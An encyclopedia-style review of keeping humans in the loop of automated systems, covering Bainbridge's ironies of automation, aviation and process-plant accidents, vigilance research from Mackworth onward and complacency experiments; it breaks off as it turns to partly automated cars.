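# Keeping humans in the loop of automated systems: design approaches and their limits since the 1980s

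## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when a person still takes part in running it. Engineers apply the term to pilots who fly with an autopilot, operators of power stations and chemical plants, drivers of partly automated cars, doctors who read scans with the help of software, and users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. The usual reason for keeping a person involved is safety. Machines break down or meet conditions their designers did not foresee, and someone should be there to notice and act. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the mid-twentieth century over how to design for this role and whether people can perform it at all.

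### The loop and the person's place in it

The loop is a control loop, a cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and observing the result. In a house with a boiler but no thermostat, someone feels that the living room is cold, decides to heat it, turns the boiler on, and later feels whether the room is warm enough, which starts the next cycle. A thermostat does this without a person by measuring the temperature, comparing it with a setting, switching the boiler on or off, and measuring again.

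A householder with a thermostat can be in the loop, on the loop or out of it. If the boiler fires only after the householder presses a button to confirm, the householder is in the loop, because a person takes part in every cycle. If the thermostat runs the boiler by itself while the householder watches the display and can switch it off, the householder is on the loop. A householder who has forgotten the setting, and no longer knows whether the boiler is running or how to stop it, is out of the loop. Nobody designs a system to put people out of the loop. It happens when they lose track of what the system is doing, even if their official role is on the loop or in it.

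Most real systems contain several nested loops. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, traced them through an airline flight. The innermost loop damps a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too fast for a pilot to control, so an automatic device does it without the crew. The next loop keeps the aircraft pointed in the right direction from moment to moment, which the pilot can do by hand or leave to the autopilot. The loop outside that is navigation, and the outermost covers rare decisions such as diverting to another airport, which Wiener and Curry expected pilots to keep. A pilot can therefore be in one loop, on another and absent from a third at the same time.

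### Monitoring, intervention and the last line of defence

The person kept in the loop has up to three jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines two of them separately, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continuously observing a system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention means responding to a risk that monitoring reveals, by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. To intervene, the person must both understand that action is necessary and have the means to carry it out.

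Two of the accidents Wiener and Curry collected show why the separation matters. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were absorbed in a landing-gear light that had not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and they flew a working aircraft into the ground in a slow spiral, despite having full instruments and an altitude chime sounding. Their monitoring failed, so they never intervened. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles in 1979, a device meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine malfunctioned and turned the blades of the right propeller edge-on to the wind, which ended its thrust. The crew reacted immediately but shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft.

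The third job is to be the last line of defence between an error and harm. This is a position in a sequence more than an activity, and it changes how much the other two jobs matter. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that marks possible bleeding on head scans. Radiologists review the marks, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. A radiologist who works alone at night does the same checking as one backed by these colleagues, but is also the last line of defence.

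Gaube and colleagues also distinguish handover, where the person takes control because the system has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, where the person has to find the fault in an output and decide whether to override it. A handover may come with a warning, but an error may not, since a wrong diagnosis on a screen can look exactly like a right one.

Researchers describe how people fare in these jobs with a handful of terms:

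- **Situation awareness** is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Some definitions, including the one that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use, stop at perception and comprehension, but a person who has to step in also needs the anticipation.
- **Vigilance decrement** is the fall in a person's detection of rare signals as time on watch grows.
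- **Complacency** is monitoring a machine less than its actual reliability warrants. A pilot who seldom looks at the instruments of a very dependable autopilot is not necessarily complacent.
- **Automation bias** is following a machine's advice, or taking its silence as an all-clear, in place of checking for oneself. Complacency concerns how much a person looks, and automation bias concerns what the person does with the machine's answer.
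- **Degree of automation** is how much of a task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and how far it acts alone within each.

The stages in that last definition are usually acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In their textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) illustrate degrees of automation with systems that keep aircraft from hitting the ground. One kind recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot is free to ignore. Another has a higher degree of automation because it takes control if the pilot fails to act. Several numbered scales exist for grading such differences.

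### From the Fitts list to the flight deck

The question of which tasks to leave to people predates today's computers. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), a group of ten psychologists, addressed it in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, written for the American board planning future air traffic control. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

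Designers know this as the Fitts list, and they took from it the rule that each task should go to whichever does it better, the human or the machine. The rule is hard to apply. Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019), in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, note that researchers disagree about the criteria for dividing the work. The entries also go out of date, as Fitts's group foresaw when it wrote that nobody could tell what future machines might do. Perceiving patterns was on the human side of the list in 1951, but software now marks suspect regions on medical scans.

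The same report's warning about monitoring has held up better than the lists. The group considered four future roles for the human operator: none at all, monitor of an automatic system, performer of the critical functions in a semi-automatic one, and main controller with better displays and computers. It had strong doubts about the monitor's role. It argued that people who are inactive for long periods become bored and inattentive, and that someone who takes over in an emergency needs to have understood the traffic both at that moment and for a short time before. It concluded that human work should be active and that, as a rule, machines should monitor people. It is not quite clear how firmly the group held this view, because its research programme lists people's inability to monitor efficiently as a hypothesis that still needed testing. The chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers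 to dispute the point and thought research could settle it.

Engineers nevertheless moved operators towards a monitoring role. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three 15-year phases. Researchers worked first on displays and controls, then on models of the whole closed loop, including the operator, and finally on computers that aid the operator's decisions or carry them out. Supervisory control became prominent in the last phase. A person steering a distant robot arm by hand, under the sea or in space, may see the effect of each movement only after a signal delay. It can be easier to give the arm a small goal, let a computer at the site handle the fast feedback control, and watch, stepping in when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this approach for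 underwater search, recovery and manipulation.

Two years later, Wiener and Curry examined the issue in airline cockpits. Microprocessors had made it feasible to automate many of the crew's tasks, and Wiener and Curry thought the main question was whether airlines should do so. They asked when a person should be part of the control loop, and what the drawbacks were of including or excluding one. They had little patience with lists of what people and machines do better.

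Wiener and Curry's most useful step was to treat control and monitoring as functions that can be automated independently. With an autopilot, the machine controls and the pilot monitors. With a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is in danger of striking terrain, the pilot may be flying by hand while the machine monitors. In their scheme, leaving both functions to the crew brings high workload and fatigue, while automating both brings boredom, complacency and an erosion of competence. They did not oppose automation in general. Crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since the United States mandated ground proximity warnings in 1974, and they rated the device very favourably despite its frequent false alarms.

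Wiener and Curry drew on accident and incident reports, interviews with crews and managers, and a letter from a head of flight training who saw "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after eight or nine months on a highly automated jet. Such evidence can show that a failure happens, but it is little help in estimating how often. Their evidence on lost flying skill was even weaker, since they knew of no accident in which investigators had cited it. They left a long list of questions to be tested by experiment. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published the best-known account of the underlying problem in a paper on the "ironies" of automation.

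### One phrase in several fields

The phrase has since spread well beyond aviation, and its meaning has changed. Mitchell and colleagues trace it through three traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human gives feedback or labels data for a program to learn from. They see all three roles coming together in the user of an AI agent, who has to guard against its mistakes, approve its actions and, often without thinking about it, provide material for further training.

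These roles require different things, and a product can have a human in the loop in one sense but not in another. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make this point most forcefully in *Humanwashing*. They accept that machine learning with human feedback forms a real loop, but its purpose is to improve the program, and it gives no assurance about any particular decision. They also distinguish a control loop, in which instructions flow back to what is being controlled, from the everyday sense in which a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" by passing on information. They use "humanwashing" to mean calling a system "human in the loop" to make it sound safer than it is. They would drop the metaphor for software that ranks job applicants or scores loans, because the outcome does not routinely return to the sources of the information. That seems right as a description of such systems, but we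 still need some way to say what the person in them does.

### Producing a decision and correcting one

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a definition that doesn't depend on there being a loop. They ask what would happen if the person contributed nothing. If the process could not then produce a decision, the person's involvement is constitutive, and they compare it to a gate. If the process would still produce a decision, but the person could prevent, change or override the result, the involvement is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. They reserve "in the loop" for constitutive involvement and "on the loop" for corrective involvement.

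Requiring a person's approval and allowing a veto have different results when the person stops paying attention, though the difference is easy to miss on a screen and scales of automation put the two on neighbouring steps. Suppose that one payment program sends money only after a clerk approves, and another announces each payment and sends it after ten minutes unless the clerk objects. If the clerk falls asleep, the first program sends no payments, while the second sends them all.

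Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. A person may watch in real time and step in before a decision takes effect, review the records each week and adjust how the system behaves afterwards, or set limits before it runs. Baum and Laux apply this to an automated car. If the driver has to confirm each lane change, the driver's role in lane changes is constitutive. If the car picks its own route and the driver can override it, the driver's role in routing is corrective. Emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct as it happens, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some corrective influence.

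Baum and Laux also conclude, contrary to common usage, that a human in the loop does not necessarily provide oversight. They define human oversight as a corrective role held by someone with the preparation and real capacity to reduce risk. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every payment, and does so without looking, is in the loop but does not provide oversight. One person can both help run a process and oversee it, but that involvement may leave them without the distance to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues define oversight more broadly and include the validation of outputs.

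The taxonomy is a conceptual argument and includes no empirical tests. Its classifications also depend on where one draws the boundaries of the process. For example, a judge who consults a program's estimate of reoffending risk is constitutive for the sentence, but the program produces the estimate without the judge. Readers can still use the taxonomy to ask what role the human plays in a system advertised as having a human in the loop.

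Other papers, including *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), have begun to use the term "on the loop", but usage remains unsettled. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) applies the term to the supervision of low-risk systems, so whether it fits depends on how much is at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

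Nearly all the industry practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, would keep people in the loop at first and gradually take them out as confidence in the system grows. By Baum and Laux's test, the person's role changes in kind once the system no longer waits for a person. In one defence case, national law ruled out that step because it required human responsibility for lethal decisions, however capable the system became.

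## Why does automating a task make the human's remaining work harder?

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the work left to people can be harder than the work the machine took over, because taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult. A person moved from in the loop to on the loop may therefore have harder work, even if they seem to have less of it. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck.

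### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge began with designers who think operators are unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also cannot remove operators completely, because someone must still do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them.

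Once a task is automated, the operator has to monitor the system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator may make the process swing, and will struggle to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of their own misjudged actions. Manual control is probably needed because something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have less skill and more to do.

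Operators need to know the process to diagnose a fault. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and Bainbridge thought that operators develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

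The operator also needs a picture of the plant's current state, which includes readings as well as predictions and decisions that the operator has already made and will need later. Building this picture takes time, so operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine must act on very little information.

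Monitoring alone is also hard. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect faults, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

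Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking operators to check a computer that does the job better than they do. If designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer can make them faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria. The operator can't verify these decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the computer was given the job because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how the operator can judge its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also thought it was a bad job because it was very boring yet carried a lot of responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

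### Her proposals

Bainbridge did not think that one solution would suit every plant. The choice depended on, among other things, how fast the process changes, how often it fails and what it costs to shut down. She saw difficulties in nearly everything she suggested:

| Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Alarms that lead the operator to the fault, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary | A mass of flashing red lights confuses people. |
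| Screens that show the values the process should have | Operators will not watch the screen if failure is very unlikely, and those who rely on it may be lost if it goes blank in an emergency. |
| Automation that fails obviously | A controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so it must also watch for unusual movements in the process. |
| Computer decisions made by methods, and at a pace, that people can follow | This may not be the most efficient way to run the process. |
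| A short period of hands-on control in every shift | Some plants might find the idea "laughable", and they would have to provide simulators. |
| Practice on simulators | Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. Fast, accurate reactions require a high-fidelity simulator. |

For failures that require an immediate response, her advice depended on the time available. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. A person can do this if the process can safely run for several minutes while they find out what is happening. With less time, operators can fall back on responses they have practised until they no longer need to think. They would have to practise often, and someone would have to understand the system well enough to be sure the drills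 cover every category of failure.

Bainbridge was strictest about failures that develop within a few seconds, as they can in a pressurised water reactor. These need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Keeping the operator in the loop would not help, because there are no earlier warning signs for even a manual operator to notice.

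The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Their operators get less practice from ordinary work than operators of a plant with frequent alarms.

### How well the argument holds up

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and some parts of her argument have firmer support than others. The smooth control of experienced operators, the early arrivals in the control room and the half-hour limit on attention are observations, made by her or by other researchers. The night shift that switched to manual control is a single anecdote. She inferred from the general fact that unused skills fade that an expert who only monitors "may" become a novice again, and she did not estimate how long this takes. The loss of skill from one generation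 to the next was a forecast.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so Bainbridge's logical argument that monitoring automation is an "impossible task" is too strong. An operator who cannot calculate the best sequence of valve settings can still see that a tank is about to overflow. Her argument works better where judging the result takes the same knowledge as reaching it, as with a medical diagnosis that no further test can confirm.

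She also cited experiments in which automation helped. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning in more depth when something went wrong with the aircraft, perhaps because they were free to think about other things. The pilots reported less planning when the trouble was in the environment and the autopilot was dealing with it. So automation does not always make the remaining work harder, and its effect depends largely on what else the person has to do at the time.

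Many of Bainbridge's remedies assume a process slow enough for people to join in. In *Flying by the seat of their pants*, Baxter and Cartlidge (2013) tested her ideas on high-frequency trading, in which programs buy shares and may sell them a fraction of a second later. A person takes 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a simple sound or light. The fastest trades at the time took about 10 microseconds, so a program could make at least 15,000 of them before a trader reacted, a difference too large for practice to overcome.

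Bainbridge's rule about fast failures fits financial trading well. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell about 600 points in five minutes. According to Baxter and Cartlidge, prices stabilised only when an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. They also discuss a proposal for minimum resting periods on all trades, which resembles her idea of making computers work at a pace people can follow.

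Diagnosis can be difficult even when people have time to react. Baxter and Cartlidge also describe how the trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software in August 2012 and lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before it stopped the program. Traders can react to a signal much faster than that, but they first have to realise that something is wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in October 2013 that Knight had failed to install the new code on one of its servers, where incoming orders then triggered a defunct function.

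### Later verdicts

Thirty years after the original paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reviewed case studies from three fields that rely heavily on technology in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?* (2012). They found that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They also described a new one in cloud computing, where computing power is so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures and end up with less dependable systems. Because they relied on published or reported cases, they could not determine how widespread the problems were.

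Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, compared Bainbridge's predictions with later accidents, some of which he had helped investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship making turns he could not explain, took over the steering and made the turns worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The mate acted much like Bainbridge's operator who sets a process swinging, though it is less clear that he had lost a skill he once had. The investigators' findings included the captains' settings and inadequate training in the navigation system.

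In another case, an engine on a Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated more and more until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the crew recovered. Bainbridge had warned that automation could hide a failure in this way. Having more time to diagnose a failure does not necessarily help. After an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, controllers in Canada misread the alarms for over 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps. Their supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

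Strauch concluded that the ironies were unresolved and would probably remain so. Nobody can guarantee a system without faults, so the public and regulators will keep demanding that people be available. He also noted that companies do not always follow Bainbridge's advice. The airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, after its pilots failed to notice their falling airspeed, had discouraged even occasional manual flying. Among the ironies he added are that automation can conceal weaknesses a pilot already had, and that designers keep adding functions that operators have too little training to master.

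These accidents show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen. They can't be used to estimate reliably how often, because Strauch did not count the times people took over successfully. He also acknowledged that accidents had become rarer. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, but when he wrote, the country's most recent fatal airliner crash was the one in 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training.

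A system can become safer even as its operators get worse at stepping in. Suppose an old system fails 100 times a year and its operators prevent an accident in 90 of those cases, leaving ten accidents. A new system fails ten times a year, and its operators, who are out of practice, prevent an accident in only five cases. There are now five accidents a year instead of ten, even though the operators' success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%.

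Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. She calls this the "automation conundrum". Because it concerns how well people step in, it does not by itself show whether automation makes the system safer.

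Endsley thinks all of Bainbridge's points apply to AI, and adds five ironies. One is that AI is "still not that intelligent". She was judging the systems of 2023, and described ChatGPT as only rephrasing information and predicting likely words. AI has since gone well beyond that. The other four get worse as AI improves. People understand the system less, become worse at compensating for its shortcomings, and find its limits and biases harder to see. As it communicates more naturally, they also find it harder to judge how far to trust it.

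Three of Endsley's arguments go further than Bainbridge's. An AI system that keeps learning may change after people have learned how it behaves, so their knowledge can go out of date even if they use the system every day. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, so their check is not independent. And they may not realise that they have lost track of the situation. She cites a review of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures.

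Mitchell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents and summarize it as "Oversight degrades the overseer". This is too broad. In Bainbridge's account, skill fades because the person no longer does the task, so someone who oversees an agent on some days and does the same work by hand on others might keep the skill.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation all treat variation in how people work as a defect to control, when it is what makes imperfect systems function. Their example is a study of anaesthetists whose new patient monitor did not suit heart surgery, so staff went through an elaborate routine of their own before each operation to get a usable display. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish "work-as-imagined", which designers and managers plan for, from "work-as-done", which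 is what workers actually do. They would start by asking workers what gets in their way.

Hollnagel and Dekker are right that a procedure cannot cover every event, but Bainbridge had already made this point when she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker's own example weakens their case against training. They criticise Boeing for insisting that pilots needed no extra training for the 737 MAX, which had software that pilots did not know about and that could push the nose down. This criticism supports more training, of a kind that extends what people can do. Improvisation can also cause harm, as it did when the cruise ship's second mate took over the steering. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variation "within acceptable limits", which someone still has to set.

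## Can people reliably watch a machine that seldom fails?

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention goes back to a problem in the Second World War. Radar operators on British aircraft hunting German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more blips as a watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His experiments began the laboratory study of vigilance.

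### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth reduced the radar operator's job to watching a pointer. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface one step every second, but took a double step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about 1,200 steps. The subject sat alone for up to two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step.

Subjects did clearly better in the first half hour than in any later one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the session. The drop was modest, but it also occurred outside the laboratory. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, reports that the Air Force sorted its records of submarine detections by time on watch and found a similarly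 rapid drop.

The half-hour figure has held up fairly well as an average. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, he found a small loss that was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, including Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which he attributed to eye fatigue as well as declining attention. He was scathing about the data because few experimenters had properly measured how well their subjects could detect the signal before the watch began, most gave too little practice, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the decline. The average curve also describes groups better than individuals, whose performance seldom follows it closely. The half-hour figure therefore marks roughly when most of the average loss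 has already happened, rather than a point at which attention gives out.

Small changes to the task can remove the decline altogether. Broadbent collected the results of Mackworth and others:

| Change to the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Two people take alternate half hours | Performance stays roughly constant. |
| A telephone call after an hour asks the subject to do better | Performance recovers fully, then fades after another half hour. |
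| The subject hears after each signal whether they caught it | There is no decline over two hours. |
| The experimenter stays in the room | Performance improves sharply. |
| Each signal stays visible for more than two seconds | There is no decline. |
| A map shows when to be especially vigilant | The decline remains. |
| The subject also presses a second key at every ordinary step | The decline remains. |

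Feedback after every signal worked best, but it is hard to provide on a real watch because someone would already have to know which signals were genuine. The results in the last two rows give little hope that instructions or busywork would fix the problem. Subjects who knew when to expect danger did no better, and pressing a key every second did not keep subjects' attention on the pointer. Bainbridge suspected the same of operators who copy readings into a log.

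How long a signal lasts matters a great deal when people monitor machines. In Broadbent's experiment, subjects watched twenty dials, and a dangerous reading stayed on the dial until they responded. They were no slower at the end than at the start. A fault that leaves a warning light on is therefore easier to guard against than one that shows for a second and disappears. Adams, however, found no significant effect of signal duration on the decline in performance over time, so the rule may have exceptions. Performance can also be steady without being good. When Adams and his colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, performance hardly fell, but it was far from perfect throughout.

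### What declines, and why

A watcher may miss a signal because they did not see it, or because they saw something and did not think it worth reporting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two causes by counting false alarms as well as hits. If H is the share of real signals that a person reports, and F is the share of non-signals they report, their sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

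Suppose a watcher starts by reporting 84% of the signals and 2% of the non-signals, and an hour later reports 69% and 0.5%. Hits have dropped by 15 percentage points, but d′ is just over 3 both times. The watcher can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but has become more reluctant to report a signal. If false alarms had stayed at 2%, d′ would have fallen to about 2.5, indicating a loss of sensitivity.

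Researchers disagreed from the start about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that in 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that people became stricter about what to report, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. Some researchers reconciled the results by suggesting that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly. Klein and Feltmate are not convinced, partly because people in these experiments make so few false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is close to zero, a handful of key presses can considerably change d′, the measure of sensitivity. Teichner had already refused to use d′ for a similar reason.

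Klein and Feltmate also take seriously the simpler explanation that the watcher spends part of the time looking away, daydreaming or dozing. This produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so it is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two explanations. It would matter most for someone guarding a machine. An employer can encourage a reluctant operator by making false alarms less embarrassing, but that doesn't help an operator who isn't looking.

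Two older accounts try to explain why attention fails. According to the overload account, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the mind can restore it. According to the underload account, watching is so dull that people's minds wander. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) find support for both in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In some experiments, the decline was larger when the task was more demanding. In others, people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, or reported more stray thoughts as the session went on.

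The two explanations call for conflicting remedies. If the watcher is overloaded, the designer should provide rest and less to inspect, but if the watcher is underloaded, the designer should provide more to do. A possible compromise is that both extremes impair performance. In one experiment, performance declined markedly when the mental load was low or high but not when it was intermediate, though a later experiment did not reproduce this.

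Newer theories drop the idea that attention runs out. In one, the amount of attention stays constant, but people gradually lose control over it and it drifts to their own thoughts. In another, people continually weigh the task against other things they could be doing, though not necessarily consciously. These theories fit more of the evidence but are harder to refute. Teichner complained that every theory could explain the decline, which he took as a sign of how little anyone understood about vigilance, and his complaint still applies.

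The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and calls the decline iatrogenic, meaning that investigators cause it by imposing a pointless watch on people. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that researchers have also seen it in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving. But they cite a study of mammogram reading, where a miss could be fatal, that found no decline over time in people's ability to spot the critical signs. The laboratory work gives good reason to expect some decline during a long, dull watch, but it does not show how large the decline would be in a control room.

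### Watching while doing something else

Mackworth's subjects mostly had nothing to do but watch. Pilots and plant operators usually check on automation in between other jobs, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested what difference this makes. They had 40 people do four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Each person did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch.

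Parasuraman and colleagues varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people, reliability stayed high or low throughout. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine alternated. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

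The last result rules out the simplest explanation, that people could not see the failures or could not keep looking for them for half an hour. People missed failures when steering and fuel competed for their attention. In Mackworth's experiment, by contrast, the signal was brief and people missed it even with nothing else to do.

The experiment supports the claim that people become worse at catching a machine's failures when its performance never varies. It does not establish the broader claim that people watch a machine less as it gets better, because the groups with constant reliability included people whose routine always performed poorly. The routine must also have failed far more often than an airliner's autopilot does, because otherwise there would have been too few failures to count in half an hour.

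In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a machine that failed only once. This is more realistic than a test with repeated failures, because someone who has already caught a few knows that the machine needs watching. Participants with several tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early.

In 2010, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency generally results from how people divide their attention among tasks. Manual tasks go wrong immediately when neglected and automated ones usually don't, so people shift their attention to the manual work. On this account, complacency should appear mainly when people are busy, and it needn't involve laziness or a careless character. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to it as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it.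 They attributed automation bias to the same division of attention. That bias also matters when a person has to approve a machine's actions one by one.

### Complacency or sensible sampling?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two engineering psychologists, argued that a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. A person in charge of several instruments cannot watch them all at once, so it makes sense to look least often at the ones that seldom fail. Even someone who checks each instrument as often as they should will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less.

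In a simple model, each look at a machine interrupts other work, causing a loss of k. The machine fails λ times an hour, and each failure causes a loss of c per hour until someone notices it. If the person looks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total loss per hour is k/T + λcT/2. This is lowest when T = √(2k/λc). If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, the person should look at it a tenth as often.

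Occasional checks work for a fault that lasts until someone finds it. But suppose that checking once an hour is the best policy overall, and one kind of fault shows for only five minutes. A person following that policy will miss it eleven times out of twelve. They have done nothing wrong, and telling them to be more careful would only make them worse at their other work.

This objection seems logically right, since whether an operator is complacent depends on how reliable the machine actually is. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from missed failures, which are not enough to show it by that standard. The near-perfect detection in the single-task condition does not settle the question either, because participants had no other work to interrupt, and even someone who monitored optimally would have watched constantly.

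One result of the 1993 experiment is harder to explain as sensible sampling. People who checked as often as the failures justified should have watched the constantly unreliable routine closely, and caught more of its failures than those of a routine that was unreliable only half the time. If the people monitoring the constantly unreliable routine, considered on their own, caught fewer failures than those whose routine varied, they were probably checking too little.

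Better evidence would have to come from measuring how often people check the machine. Experimenters could track people's eyes, or make them open a window to see each reading, and compare the results with a calculated optimum. They could also increase the penalty for missing a failure and see whether people look more often. If the machine's reliability and the other tasks stay the same, someone who already knows the machine has no reason to look less in the last ten minutes of a session than in the first, so a decline would point to failing attention. Eye tracking alone could mislead, though, because a person can look straight at a display without taking in what it shows.

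The two views have much the same implication for a designer. People who neglect a reliable machine will miss its rare failures, and even people who sample it sensibly will miss brief ones. The views differ on whether better training or stronger motivation could help.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. The car may give no warning when it meets something it cannot handle. Supervising the car is closer to Mackworth's task than most jobs are, and researchers have tested it in much the same way.

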